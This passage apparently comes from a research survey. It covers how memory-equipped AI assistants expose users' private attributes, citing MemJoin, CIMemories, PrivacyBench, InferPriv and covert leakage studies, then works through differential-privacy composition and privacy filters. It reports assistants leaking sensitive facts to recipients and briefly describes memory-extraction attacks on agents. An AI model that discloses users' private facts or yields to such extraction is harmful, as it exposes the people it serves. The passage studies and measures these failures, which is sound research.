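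*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) shows how quickly such guesses can accumulate. In a pilot with only two invented people, researchers gave models three facts about each person and had them update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. The prompt told the models to keep what they had already written. By the end, the profiles written by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 contained more than 120 inferred attributes. GPT-5.4-nano, given the same prompt, dropped most of its inferred attributes from one round to the next, so accumulation depends on the model as well as the prompt.

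To study refusals, Kaneko and colleagues used simulations in which the users had instructions not to state their attributes and software blocked most messages that did. When the assistant brought up health insurance, users without it declined to discuss the subject 21% of the time, and insured users 7% of the time. A refusal therefore multiplies an observer's odds that the user is uninsured by

$$\frac{0.21}{0.07} = 3.$$

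Non-citizens refused nearly five times as often as citizens to answer the question about citizenship (24% versus 5%). After a refusal to answer the question about insurance, the model was more likely to guess that a user was uninsured. This exposed more of the uninsured users, as the model's accuracy for them rose from 27% to 41%, but it also mislabeled more of the insured users, for whom accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

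Claude simulated the users, including their refusals, so these factors reflect a language model's portrayal of what people find embarrassing. Real people may be more guarded about their income and less about their insurance. Their refusals would still reveal something unless they were equally likely to refuse whatever the answer was, and few people are that consistent.

### Evidence from real people

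Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight adults each brought requests from their own lives to an assistant over 30 sessions. The assistant's access to its notes switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight basic attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth. After each session, a model guessed those attributes from the accumulated record, and participants later marked the guesses as right or wrong.

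For all eight participants, the model made more of its first correct guesses in sessions with memory on (31 in total) than in sessions with memory off (7 in total). Half the participants had started with memory off, so the difference isn't just due to easy attributes coming out in the first few sessions. If memory made no difference, all eight would show this pattern about once in 256 trials. For seven of the eight, the model also correctly guessed at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating.

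The pilot makes it much more likely that the effect exists in people, but with eight participants it was too small to show how large the effect is. The participants were also following an instruction that ordinary users don't have. Even so, they affirmed 11% of the assistant's mentions when memory was on and left 80% uncorrected.

Feeling remembered may also make people more willing to talk. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice assistant with memory in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. After each session, the students rated how comfortable they were discussing personal matters and a wide range of topics. Comfort rose by 0.081 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points from first to last. None of the other four ratings, which included enjoyment and familiarity,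 rose reliably.

When a student rated the assistant's memory one point higher, their comfort in the next session was 0.165 points higher, after allowing for how comfortable they already were. One participant said that the assistant's recall of past sessions led to further conversation. Another stopped trying to build a relationship with the assistant after it forgot their cat's name. The study measured comfort with a single system rather than how much students disclosed, and it had no comparison group without memory. The results still suggest that the simulations may miss something, because simulated users don't grow fond of an assistant.

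### Facts that give each other away

Exposure can also grow without any change in what the user says. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an upcoming appointment. In another session, the user mentions the booking's programme code. In a third, the user comes across a public directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic.

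Together, the date, the code and the directory entry show that this user is attending counselling at that clinic on that date. None of them shows this alone, because the date doesn't give the appointment's purpose, an outsider wouldn't understand the code, and the directory entry isn't about anyone in particular. When the user later asks for a packing list for the next appointment, the assistant may name the programme and the clinic in its reply, although the list needs neither.

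The directory entry adds almost nothing to the sum of log odds when read alone, but a great deal when read after the code. Software that checks each note for sensitive content as it arrives would probably let all three through, because the note that makes the others sensitive may not exist yet. Marta's notes about the clinic and the low-sugar dinners combine more loosely, since they prove nothing.

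Yang and colleagues built a test called MemJoin from 288 invented cases of this kind, covering medical care, debts, immigration and other sensitive matters. Each history has four or five sessions. The researchers accepted a case only if none of three language models could connect the user to the sensitive service from any single session, at least two could recover the whole secret from the full history, and none could do so after the researchers broke one of the links between sessions.

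Six memory systems then processed the histories. For each case, a system retrieved up to five stored items and passed them to Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The model carried out an ordinary task and was told not to volunteer private facts. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two replies linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

| What the model received | Cases disclosed |
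|---|---|
| No history | 0% |
| Items from LangMem | 5.9% |
| Items from MemoryBank | 8.7% |
| Items from Mem0 | 9.4% |
| Items from SimpleMem | 9.4% |
| Items from MemGPT | 11.1% |
| Items from A-Mem | 13.9% |
| The full history | 22.9% |

The model disclosed less with the memory systems than with the full history, partly because the systems failed to store or retrieve some of the information. LangMem's store contained the service, place and date in only 60% of trials. Other systems stored nearly everything but retrieved only part of it. When the model received all the stored items instead of five, disclosure rose for every system, to between 6.6% and 17.7%.

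However, in 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed a secret with A-Mem, it had not done so when it read the full history. A system that rewrites and links notes can apparently make some connections easier to state than they were in the original conversations.

In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the links between facts by replacing names and reference numbers that appeared in several notes with a different label in each place. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were all still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. Disclosure was lower when fewer clues tied the same facts to one person, so a check that only looks for sensitive words would miss much of the difference.

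All these percentages measure direct disclosure in the assistant's replies. The 22.9%, for example, is how often one small model revealed the secret while doing something else. Anyone who has the full history, such as a provider that stores the conversations, could presumably work out nearly all of the secrets, because the researchers kept only cases in which at least two of the three checking models had recovered the secret from that history.

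That rate also depends on the model. Across the 12 combinations of model and setting that Yang and colleagues tested, disclosure from retrieved notes ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, and larger models did not consistently disclose more or less. Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of the tasks to the required standard, so it is a poor stand-in for the leading assistants.

### What invented users can show

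Researchers can simulate the same 80 requests twice, once with an assistant that remembers and once with one that doesn't, which would be impossible with a real person. They also know the true answers, as with SynthPAI. The simulations are therefore strong evidence that the loop and the joining of facts can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

The problem with MemJoin is how the researchers chose the cases. They started from a secret and spread the clues across sessions, so every history contains clues that together reveal a secret. If only one real history in a hundred had such a chain of clues, a disclosure rate of 10% would affect one user in a thousand. Yang and colleagues did not test the system with real users.

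The main worry about the loop is that simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulators excessively cooperative and too uniform in style. A cooperative user is more likely to confirm what an assistant assumes, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. The eight-person pilot can't settle this. Its participants affirmed 11% of mentions, compared with 2% for the simulated users in the matching comparison, but software had stopped those simulated users from confirming nearly anything. Unrestricted simulated users affirmed 28%, and the pilot has no comparable figure for people who are free to say what they like.

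Simulators also imitate some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulators matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least closely. All of Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users lived in the United States and wrote in English.

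*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared 240 synthetic conversations with HOPE, an existing collection of counselling sessions. Some attributes came up significantly more often in the synthetic conversations, and others significantly more often in HOPE. A simulation could therefore overstate how readily people reveal some facts and understate how readily they reveal others, and no single correction would fix both errors.

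The simulated lives were also unusually stable. Kaneko and colleagues' software replaced any request that implied a move, a new job, a marriage or any other change to the 24 attributes. In a real record, some facts go out of date and become less useful to an observer, but a divorce or a lost job gives the user something new to confide. The 80 sessions, at about five messages each, total roughly 400 messages, well under half the average number sent by Zaman and Garimella's donors.

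## What do the assistant's replies tell other people?

Most people who hear from Marta's assistant, such as her manager, her landlord or hotel staff, see only the messages it writes on her behalf, not her notes or chats. But the model may have her whole record in its prompt when it writes those messages, so a message about a lease can end up mentioning her health.

### When it is appropriate to pass on a fact

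Some messages need personal facts. A doctor has to know Marta's symptoms, and a loan officer has to know her income. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the setting it belongs to, a standard she called contextual integrity. In a medical setting, for example, patients can appropriately share details of their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

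The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender shares it. When Marta tells her doctor in confidence that she has diabetes, all five are appropriate. If her assistant tells her manager the same fact, the recipient is wrong.

Privacy loss is the same whether or not an observer was entitled to know, because the observer's odds shift by the same factor either way. Contextual integrity separates the two cases, but someone has to decide what the norms for sharing information are.

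### Messages written from a full memory

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built a test based on the theory. They generated ten invented people with about 147 attributes each, covering finance, health, housing, legal matters and other parts of life. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. An attribute can be necessary for one task and out of place in another. On average, seven attributes are necessary for a task and 84 are out of place.

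GPT-5 labelled every attribute for every task while playing three kinds of people: one who guards their privacy closely, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only if it was the same every time for all three. This leaves more than 50 attributes per task unscored, so the test covers only clear-cut cases.

The model under test received all of a person's memories and wrote five versions of each message. A second model then listed the attributes that each message stated. As in the MemJoin experiment, only explicit statements counted. Let $R(y, a)$ be 1 if message $y$ states attribute $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. An attribute counts as violated if

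$$\max_{t,\,i} R(y_{t,i}, a) = 1,$$

where $t$ runs over the tasks in which the attribute is out of place and $i$ over the five versions. One slip is enough. The table compares the share of attributes violated with the share of necessary attributes that the messages included.

| Model | Attributes violated | Necessary attributes included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
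| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 69% is the share of a person's attributes that leaked at least once in up to 230 messages, not the chance that a message contains something it shouldn't.

Violations accumulated with use. With GPT-5, they rose from 0.1% of attributes after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times. For a person with 147 attributes, that is roughly 14 facts after 40 messages and 37 after 200. Repetition matters because the model leaked different attributes in response to identical prompts. An attribute with a 5% chance of appearing in any one message has a chance of

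$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of appearing in at least one of five. A developer who tries each request once will miss most such leaks.

But these facts go to different people. The landlord learns one and the bank another, so no single recipient's transcript contains all 37 unless the recipients share what they learn. The total measures how much of Marta's life has reached someone who shouldn't have it, which differs from her privacy loss to any one observer.

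Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested the effect of a fuller memory. They kept the number of necessary attributes constant and gradually added ones that were inappropriate for the task. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but its messages included no more of the information the tasks needed.

Some mistakes were crude, such as telling a landlord the date on which a nursing board had suspended the user's licence, or telling emergency room staff about a withheld $3,500 bonus. More often, the model chose the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it didn't. More cautious instructions reduced its violations but also led it to leave out more of the necessary facts.

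### When the other person is fishing

The recipients in CIMemories never write back. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had a language model play an acquaintance who tries to learn a secret in up to ten rounds of conversation. The assistant answers on behalf of one of 48 invented users and can retrieve that user's messages, purchases, blog posts and chats with AI systems. In one example, the secret is a surprise party, and the acquaintance mustn't find out the date.

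The five assistants revealed the whole secret in 15.8% of conversations on average. The highest rate was 26.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the acquaintance asked directly. The assistants revealed the secret almost as often when the acquaintance only steered the conversation towards a related topic (15.3%) as when the acquaintance asked directly (16.3%).

An instruction to protect the user's secrets cut the average to 5.1%. It also reduced how often the assistants withheld a secret from someone allowed to know it, from 35.7% to 27.8%, so the trade-off in CIMemories is not inevitable. But the instruction was unreliable. Under direct questioning, Kimi K2 leaked more with it (18.1%) than without it (14.6%). In more than 60% of turns, with or without the instruction, the software retrieved a document containing a secret the acquaintance wasn't entitled to know and gave it to the model, so the only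 safeguard was the model leaving the secret out of its reply.

Determined attackers can learn more than a nosy acquaintance. Several research groups have built attacks that extract records from an AI agent's memory, in some cases just by sending it messages. The attack in *ADAM* (April 2026) adapts its questions to what earlier answers revealed about the memory, and its success rate reached 100% in the most favourable experiments. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that even when each user's memory is kept separate, records can still leak through the outside tools an agent uses.

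### What a hotel request gives away

A message can reveal a diagnosis without stating it, even when the recipient isn't hostile. Suppose a travel coordinator asks about hotel arrangements for a user with diabetes, and the assistant requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can guess the condition, but the judges in CIMemories and PrivacyBench would report no leak.

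*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this one to measure inferential leakage. The researchers gave ten invented people 27 ordinary memories each, including their jobs, hobbies, purchases, diet and one fixed appointment, then added three records that point to one of ten sensitive attributes. Six of the attributes are health conditions, two are religions, and two concern money. One of the diabetes records is a tax deduction for insulin and glucose monitors. The assistant then answered one of ten routine requests about travel, meals or scheduling. After the researchers removed implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, 950 cases remained.

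A task sometimes requires a sensitive fact. Huang and colleagues therefore measured leakage only for the 98 of 100 pairings of attribute and task in which the assistant could do everything required without the sensitive records. To identify these pairings, they had three language models list the explicit requirements in each memory and judge which tasks depended on them, and they settled any disagreements themselves.

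Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the recipient. It saw the reply but not the memory, and had no list of attributes to choose from. It named up to three private facts about the user, starting with the most likely.

A recipient might guess correctly by luck, or because of something in the person's ordinary memories. Huang and colleagues therefore ran every case again without the three sensitive records. Let $I(y)$ be 1 if any of the recipient's guesses from reply $y$ names the attribute, $y_1,\dots,y_5$ the five replies written with the sensitive records, and $y'_1,\dots,y'_5$ the five written without them. The leakage in one case is

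$$\max_i I(y_i) - \max_i I(y'_i),$$

and the reported rate is the average over all cases. In one hotel case, the recipient's first guess from a reply written with the diabetes records was diabetes. From the five control replies, it guessed only that the user was vegetarian.

Each assistant was tested with two prompts. The ordinary prompt told it to personalise the reply using the user's memories. The privacy-aware prompt also told it not to overshare sensitive information and to include only the personal details the recipient needed. In the inference columns, a case counts if any of the top three guesses was right.

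| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy-aware prompt | Inferred, privacy-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

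The privacy-aware prompt nearly eliminated direct disclosure in the first three models, but a recipient could still infer the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases, or 13% to 21% when limited to a single guess. The inference columns also count replies that state the attribute outright, so much of Muse Spark's 61.3% is probably direct disclosure. For the first three models under the privacy-aware prompt, nearly all of the counted cases are inferences from replies that don't state the attribute.

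Two features of the scoring make the rates look high. A case counts if any one of five replies reveals the attribute, so the rate for a single message is lower. The test also counts some nearly explicit disclosures as inference. In the hotel case, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin, which counted as inference because the test's list of revealing words includes "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". Other replies mentioned keeping kosher or asked for a halal meal. A longer word list would catch these, but it would be much harder to write one that caught a request for a quiet room away from the elevators, which pointed to insomnia, or for an aisle seat and extra legroom, which pointed to pregnancy.

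Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort did little to reduce inferential leakage. Under the ordinary prompt, going from low to high effort cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but inferential leakage only from 45.8% to 39.8%. Under the privacy-aware prompt, high effort was no better than medium.

When Huang and colleagues deleted the names of conditions, such as "type 1 diabetes", from the memory but kept mentions of insulin and glucose monitors, leakage under the privacy-aware prompt stayed at about 25%. It was lower, at 17.8%, when the memory stated the diagnosis without any surrounding detail. The details appear to give the model something to accommodate, so keeping diagnoses out of memory may prevent less leakage than users expect.

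Replies met the task's requirements 90% to 98% of the time, with similar rates under either prompt, so the revealing extras weren't necessary by the test's definition. But a traveller with diabetes may well want the refrigerator. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask for it without mentioning medication, and check with the user before sending a message that could reveal something sensitive.

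A hotel clerk is also less likely to speculate than a model told to find private facts, although a company could run such a model on every message it receives. On the other hand, this recipient sees only one message, while a hotel chain or an employer's travel desk may receive dozens over the years. A third request for a refrigerator reveals more than the first, and InferPriv doesn't measure how quickly such hints add up.

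### Traces that no reader would notice

A reply can leak information about a secret even when its meaning gives no hint of it. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and everything in the prompt affects those probabilities a little. A secret in the prompt can therefore make some harmless words or numbers slightly more or less common. No reader would notice this leak, and no word filter could catch it. Differential privacy accounts for it because its limit applies to every output, whatever the output means.

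Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for traces of a secret in the replies of eight commercial models. They put a random number in the prompt, told the model to keep it secret and made ordinary requests, such as for a list of numbers. All eight models refused to reveal the number when asked directly. They then trained a small model to guess the number from the harmless replies. With the most revealing kind of request, the small model recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, revealed nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more.

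Fairoze and colleagues think models leak secrets mainly by avoiding them. A model told to protect the number 47 produces lists in which 47 rarely appears, so a reader can infer the secret. When they put several numbers in the prompt and told the model to protect one, they could recover only that one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this mainly separates the two resistant models from the other six and doesn't explain the differences among those six.

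If avoidance is the cause, a sterner instruction could backfire, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. Under a terse instruction, 5% of the guessed digits were correct, compared with 64% under a long, emphatic one and 10% expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely, whatever the wording of the instruction.

Random digits are a favourable case for an observer because there are few possible values and the gap is easy to see in a list of numbers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about the number. The observer also has to practise on the same model beforehand and know how many digits the secret has.

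A second experiment is closer to an assistant's ordinary work. Fairoze and colleagues took one invented person from CIMemories and had Claude Opus 4.6 write that person's messages with some of 15 memories in the prompt and others left out. A trained classifier then judged from the text whether a given memory had been there. It answered yes in 64% of the cases where the memory was present and 32% of those where it was absent. A yes therefore multiplies an observer's odds by

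$$\frac{0.638}{0.319} = 2.$$

With a stricter threshold, the figures were 14% and 2.4%, a factor of nearly 6. A model that looked only for explicit mentions caught 8.2% at the same false alarm rate, so the classifier was detecting more than explicit mentions. These results cover one person's profile and one model. The classifier also detects only that a memory was present, and doesn't reveal its contents to an observer who didn't already know them.

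Even modest shifts, such as a factor of 2, can accumulate. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit PIN to keep secret and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order or a number differing in one digit. They then compared how well each possible PIN explained the remaining lists. In a first trial with 12 PINs, they identified none from one or three lists, but half from 20 lists. In the main test, using about 20 lists, they identified 24 of 50 new PINs exactly from 10,000 possibilities and placed 36 of the 50 among the top five candidates.

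This method needs a copy of the model itself, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It also needs replies that vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the secret was, and the researchers could identify it no better than chance. Sterner instructions reduced the leak in Qwen3-8B but didn't remove it. The researchers tested four possible PINs and a control without one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. From a single list, they identified the right condition 79% of the time under the standard instruction, and 44% of the time when the prompt warned the model that someone would check its output for leaks.

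## How is privacy loss added up over many releases?

Privacy loss can build up over many outputs even when each one satisfies differential privacy, because each may still slightly shift the odds an observer assigns to a guess about someone's data. Composition theorems give an upper bound on the total shift.

A release is any output that depends on the protected data. Suppose Marta's assistant sends a meal-planning application five menus a day for a year, 1,825 in all. Each menu draws on her notes about the clinic and the low-sugar dinners, and has an epsilon of 0.1 for those notes. A single menu can multiply the estimated odds that she has diabetes by at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, which would raise an estimated probability of 1% to at most about 1.1%. All 1,825 menus together can raise it much further.

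### Adding the epsilons

If the assistant draws each menu independently, the probability of a whole series $o_1, \dots, o_n$ is the product of the separate probabilities. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses this to prove the simplest rule, basic composition. For two records $M$ and $M'$ that differ only in the protected notes,

$$\frac{\Pr[o_1,\dots,o_n \mid M]}{\Pr[o_1,\dots,o_n \mid M']} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr[o_i \mid M]}{\Pr[o_i \mid M']} \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{\varepsilon_i} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n}.$$

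The ratios multiply, so the epsilons add. With an epsilon of 0.1 per menu, the total for a year is 1,825 × 0.1 = 182.5. That lets the odds change by a factor of about $10^{79}$, so the guarantee is worthless. With an epsilon of 0.01 per menu, the total is 18.25 and the factor is about 84 million, which is hardly better.

In practice the menus may not be independent, because the application can read today's menu before deciding what to ask tomorrow. The rule survives this. The probability of a series still splits into one factor per reply, each conditional on the replies before it:

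$$\frac{\Pr[o_1,\dots,o_n \mid M]}{\Pr[o_1,\dots,o_n \mid M']} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr[o_i \mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1}, M]}{\Pr[o_i \mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1}, M']}.$$

The application chooses each question using only the replies it has already seen and its own random choices. Given those replies, each question is equally likely under $M$ and $M'$, so the choice adds no factor. Each remaining factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon_i}$, provided the bound on reply $i$ holds whatever the earlier replies were.

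Marta's record may also change during the year. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, describe composition as a guessing game that allows for this. In every round, the observer picks two databases, a question and a method of answering that satisfies the privacy bound. A hidden bit, fixed throughout the game, determines which database supplies the answers, and the observer tries to guess it. Because the databases can change every round, the sum also covers a memory that gains notes between replies, as long as the two versions compared never differ outside the protected unit.

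The sum also covers observers who pool what they have seen. If an employer's travel desk receives 200 hotel requests based on the same notes, the sum of those 200 epsilons and the application's 1,825 limits what the two could learn by comparing transcripts. Resending a saved menu adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing, but drawing a new menu from the notes does, even if the question is the same.

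### Why the worst case almost never happens

The total of 182.5 is an extreme case. The simplest reply with an epsilon of 0.1 is a random choice between two menus. The assistant picks the low-sugar menu with a probability of 52.5% if the notes point to diabetes and 47.5% if they don't. Each low-sugar menu raises the logarithm of the application's odds of diabetes by 0.1 and each ordinary menu lowers it by 0.1, so one of each cancels out. The loss reaches 182.5 only if all 1,825 menus are low-sugar, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{510}$.

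A slightly biased coin toss is simpler than a real reply, but Kairouz and colleagues proved that no release with the same epsilon reveals more. Any other release with an epsilon of 0.1 is equivalent to tossing this coin and processing the result without going back to the notes.

The running total therefore behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. If Marta has diabetes, each menu raises the log odds by an average of 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005, or about $\varepsilon^2/2$. Over the year the drift is 9.1, and chance typically moves the total about 4.3 ($\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$) above or below that. A loss of 9.1 multiplies the odds by about 9,000, but it is far below 182.5.

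A guarantee can take advantage of this only if it tolerates rare exceptions. Approximate differential privacy does so by adding a second number, delta, to the definition:

$$\Pr[\text{transcript in } O \mid M] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{transcript in } O \mid M'] + \delta.$$

Delta is roughly the probability that the epsilon limit fails. It has to be very small, because the definition doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. An assistant that printed all of Marta's notes in one out of every million replies, and ignored them in the rest, would have an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. If 100 million users each received one reply from it, it would expose the notes of about 100 of them.

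### Advanced composition

The advanced composition theorem, which dates from 2010, accepts a small delta in exchange for a lower total. In Steinke's version, $n$ releases with pure epsilons $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ together have, for any delta above zero, a total epsilon of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i^2 + \sqrt{2 \ln(1/\delta) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i^2}.$$

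The first term is the drift and the second is a margin for luck. With a delta of one in a million, the margin is about 5.3 times the typical spread of the random walk. For the year of menus, the squares add up to 1,825 × 0.01 = 18.25, so the total is

$$\frac{18.25}{2} + \sqrt{2 \ln(10^6) \times 18.25} \approx 9.1 + 22.5 = 31.6.$$

With an epsilon of 0.01 per menu, the squared epsilons add up to 0.1825 and the total privacy loss is 2.3. The table shows how the totals grow at five menus a day, using the same delta for each advanced composition figure.

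| Period | Menus | Basic, 0.1 each | Advanced, 0.1 each | Basic, 0.01 each | Advanced, 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 35 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | 150 | 15 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| One year | 1,825 | 182.5 | 31.6 | 18.25 | 2.3 |
| Four years | 7,300 | 730 | 81.4 | 73 | 4.9 |

When each epsilon is small, the squares add little drift, and the margin for luck makes up nearly all of the total. The margin grows with the square root of the number of releases, so the total privacy loss from four years of menus at an epsilon of 0.01 is only about twice the loss from one year. At 0.1, the drift exceeds the margin after about six years, and from then on the total grows almost in proportion to the number of menus.

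A total of 31.6 still allows an observer to become practically certain, and this isn't only because the formula overestimates the loss. With the two-menu choice at 0.1, a year would produce an average of about 958 low-sugar menus if Marta has diabetes and 867 if she doesn't, and chance typically moves the count by about 21. If the application chose the figure closer to the actual count, it would be right about her diabetes 98% of the time. At 0.01, the averages are 917 and 908, and the same method would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

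A total of 2.3 means that the year's menus can't raise a 1% suspicion above about 9.5%, except with a probability of one in a million.

### When the budget is small

Most privacy budgets are closer to 2 than to 31.6, and for short series the advanced formula can give a higher total than simple addition. With a cap of 2 and a loss of 0.1 per menu, simple addition allows 20 menus, or four days' worth. The advanced formula allows only 13, for a total of 1.96, because a 14th would bring the total to 2.04. Its margin for luck is large from the start, so at 0.1 per menu it gives the lower total only from the 31st menu onwards.

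Steinke shows that when designers fix every epsilon in advance, both bounds hold, so they can use the smaller one. Kairouz and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the total. They proved that simple addition can't be improved if delta stays at zero, but that any extra delta allows a lower total. By their formula, with a delta of one in a million, a cap of 2 allows 24 menus at an epsilon of 0.1 each. The figure of 13 is therefore low because the formula behind it is loose, not because allowing a delta reduces the number of menus.

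How much the advanced formula overstates the total depends on the version. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) plots an example in which the original version gives totals 30% to 40% above the optimum. That version has about twice as much drift and would put the year of menus at 41.6 instead of 31.6. The exact formula gives about 29. For menus at 0.01, the exact formula gives about 1.9 instead of 2.3, so a full year would fit under a cap of 2.

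Even with better accounting, a cap of 2 spread evenly over a year of menus leaves little for each one. Each menu would get an epsilon of about 0.0011 under basic composition or 0.0086 under the advanced formula. At 0.0086, the assistant would choose the low-sugar menu 50.2% of the time for a user with diabetes and 49.8% of the time for anyone else, so Marta would hardly notice that it had a memory. If it used the whole budget on a single menu, it could pick the right one 88% of the time.

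### When the next loss depends on earlier replies

Advanced composition lets the observer choose questions along the way, but the designer must fix the number of releases and the epsilon of each one beforehand. This is unrealistic for an assistant because nobody knows how often Marta will want a menu, and a sensible system might give an important request an epsilon of 0.5 and a trivial one 0.01, depending on how earlier replies turned out.

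*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) pointed out this gap with examples such as an analyst who keeps asking for noisy statistics until an answer exceeds some threshold. The number of questions then depends on the answers, and the series might go on indefinitely, so no epsilon fixed at the start can describe the total privacy loss.

Rogers and colleagues showed that putting the epsilons actually used into the advanced formula after the series ends can give a wrong answer. The formula limits where the random walk is likely to be after a set number of steps, but not how high it may climb on the way. An application that tracks its own odds can stop just after a lucky run of menus has pushed them up. The more chances it has to stop, the more likely it is to stop when the loss is above the formula's limit, and the probability of that can exceed delta. Simple addition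 doesn't have this problem because it counts the full epsilon of every release.

Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a cap on the total epsilon and delta. Before each release, it checks the epsilon and delta of all releases so far, including the new one, and allows the release or halts. A valid filter keeps the whole interaction within the cap, whatever the observer does. A privacy odometer has no cap, but after each release it gives an upper limit on the loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these limits hold.

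Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works as both a filter and an odometer. Kim and colleagues use it as a filter in their assistant memory, where a private selection goes ahead only if the running total stays within the cap for every affected attribute. Rogers and colleagues also built a second filter that follows the pattern of advanced composition, but with larger constants. With a cap of 2 and a delta of one in a million, this second filter would allow only five menus at 0.1 each.

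### A cheaper filter

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of that extra cost. Their filter relies on zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of only its largest value. Roughly speaking, it requires the loss to be no larger or more variable than a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. A release with a pure epsilon of $\varepsilon_i$ costs at most

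$$\rho_i = \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{2},$$

the costs add up, and a total of $\rho$ converts back into an epsilon of

$$\rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

This is the advanced formula in another notation, but the filter adds up the privacy losses as they occur and stops before their sum exceeds the budget, so nobody has to know them in advance.

With a delta of one in a million, a cap of 2 limits $\rho$ to about 0.0676. Each menu at 0.1 uses 0.005 of that, so 13 fit. Each menu at 0.01 uses 0.00005, so 1,351 fit, enough for about nine months. If the assistant sent ten menus at 0.1, it could still send 351 at 0.01, whereas simple addition would leave room for 100.

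An observer can't defeat this filter by choosing when to stop. The proof uses a quantity, calculated from the privacy loss and the privacy parameters of the releases so far, whose expected value never rises from one release to the next. Choosing when to stop can't raise that expected value, just as a gambler can't come out ahead on average in a fair game by choosing when to leave.

The table shows how many menus fit under a cap of 2. Delta is one in a million for the three rules that use it.

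| Rule | Menus at 0.1 | Menus at 0.01 | Can epsilons be chosen along the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, no delta | 20 | 200 | Yes |
| Filter from Rogers and colleagues | 5 | About 580 | Yes |
| Filter from Whitehouse and colleagues | 13 | 1,351 | Yes |
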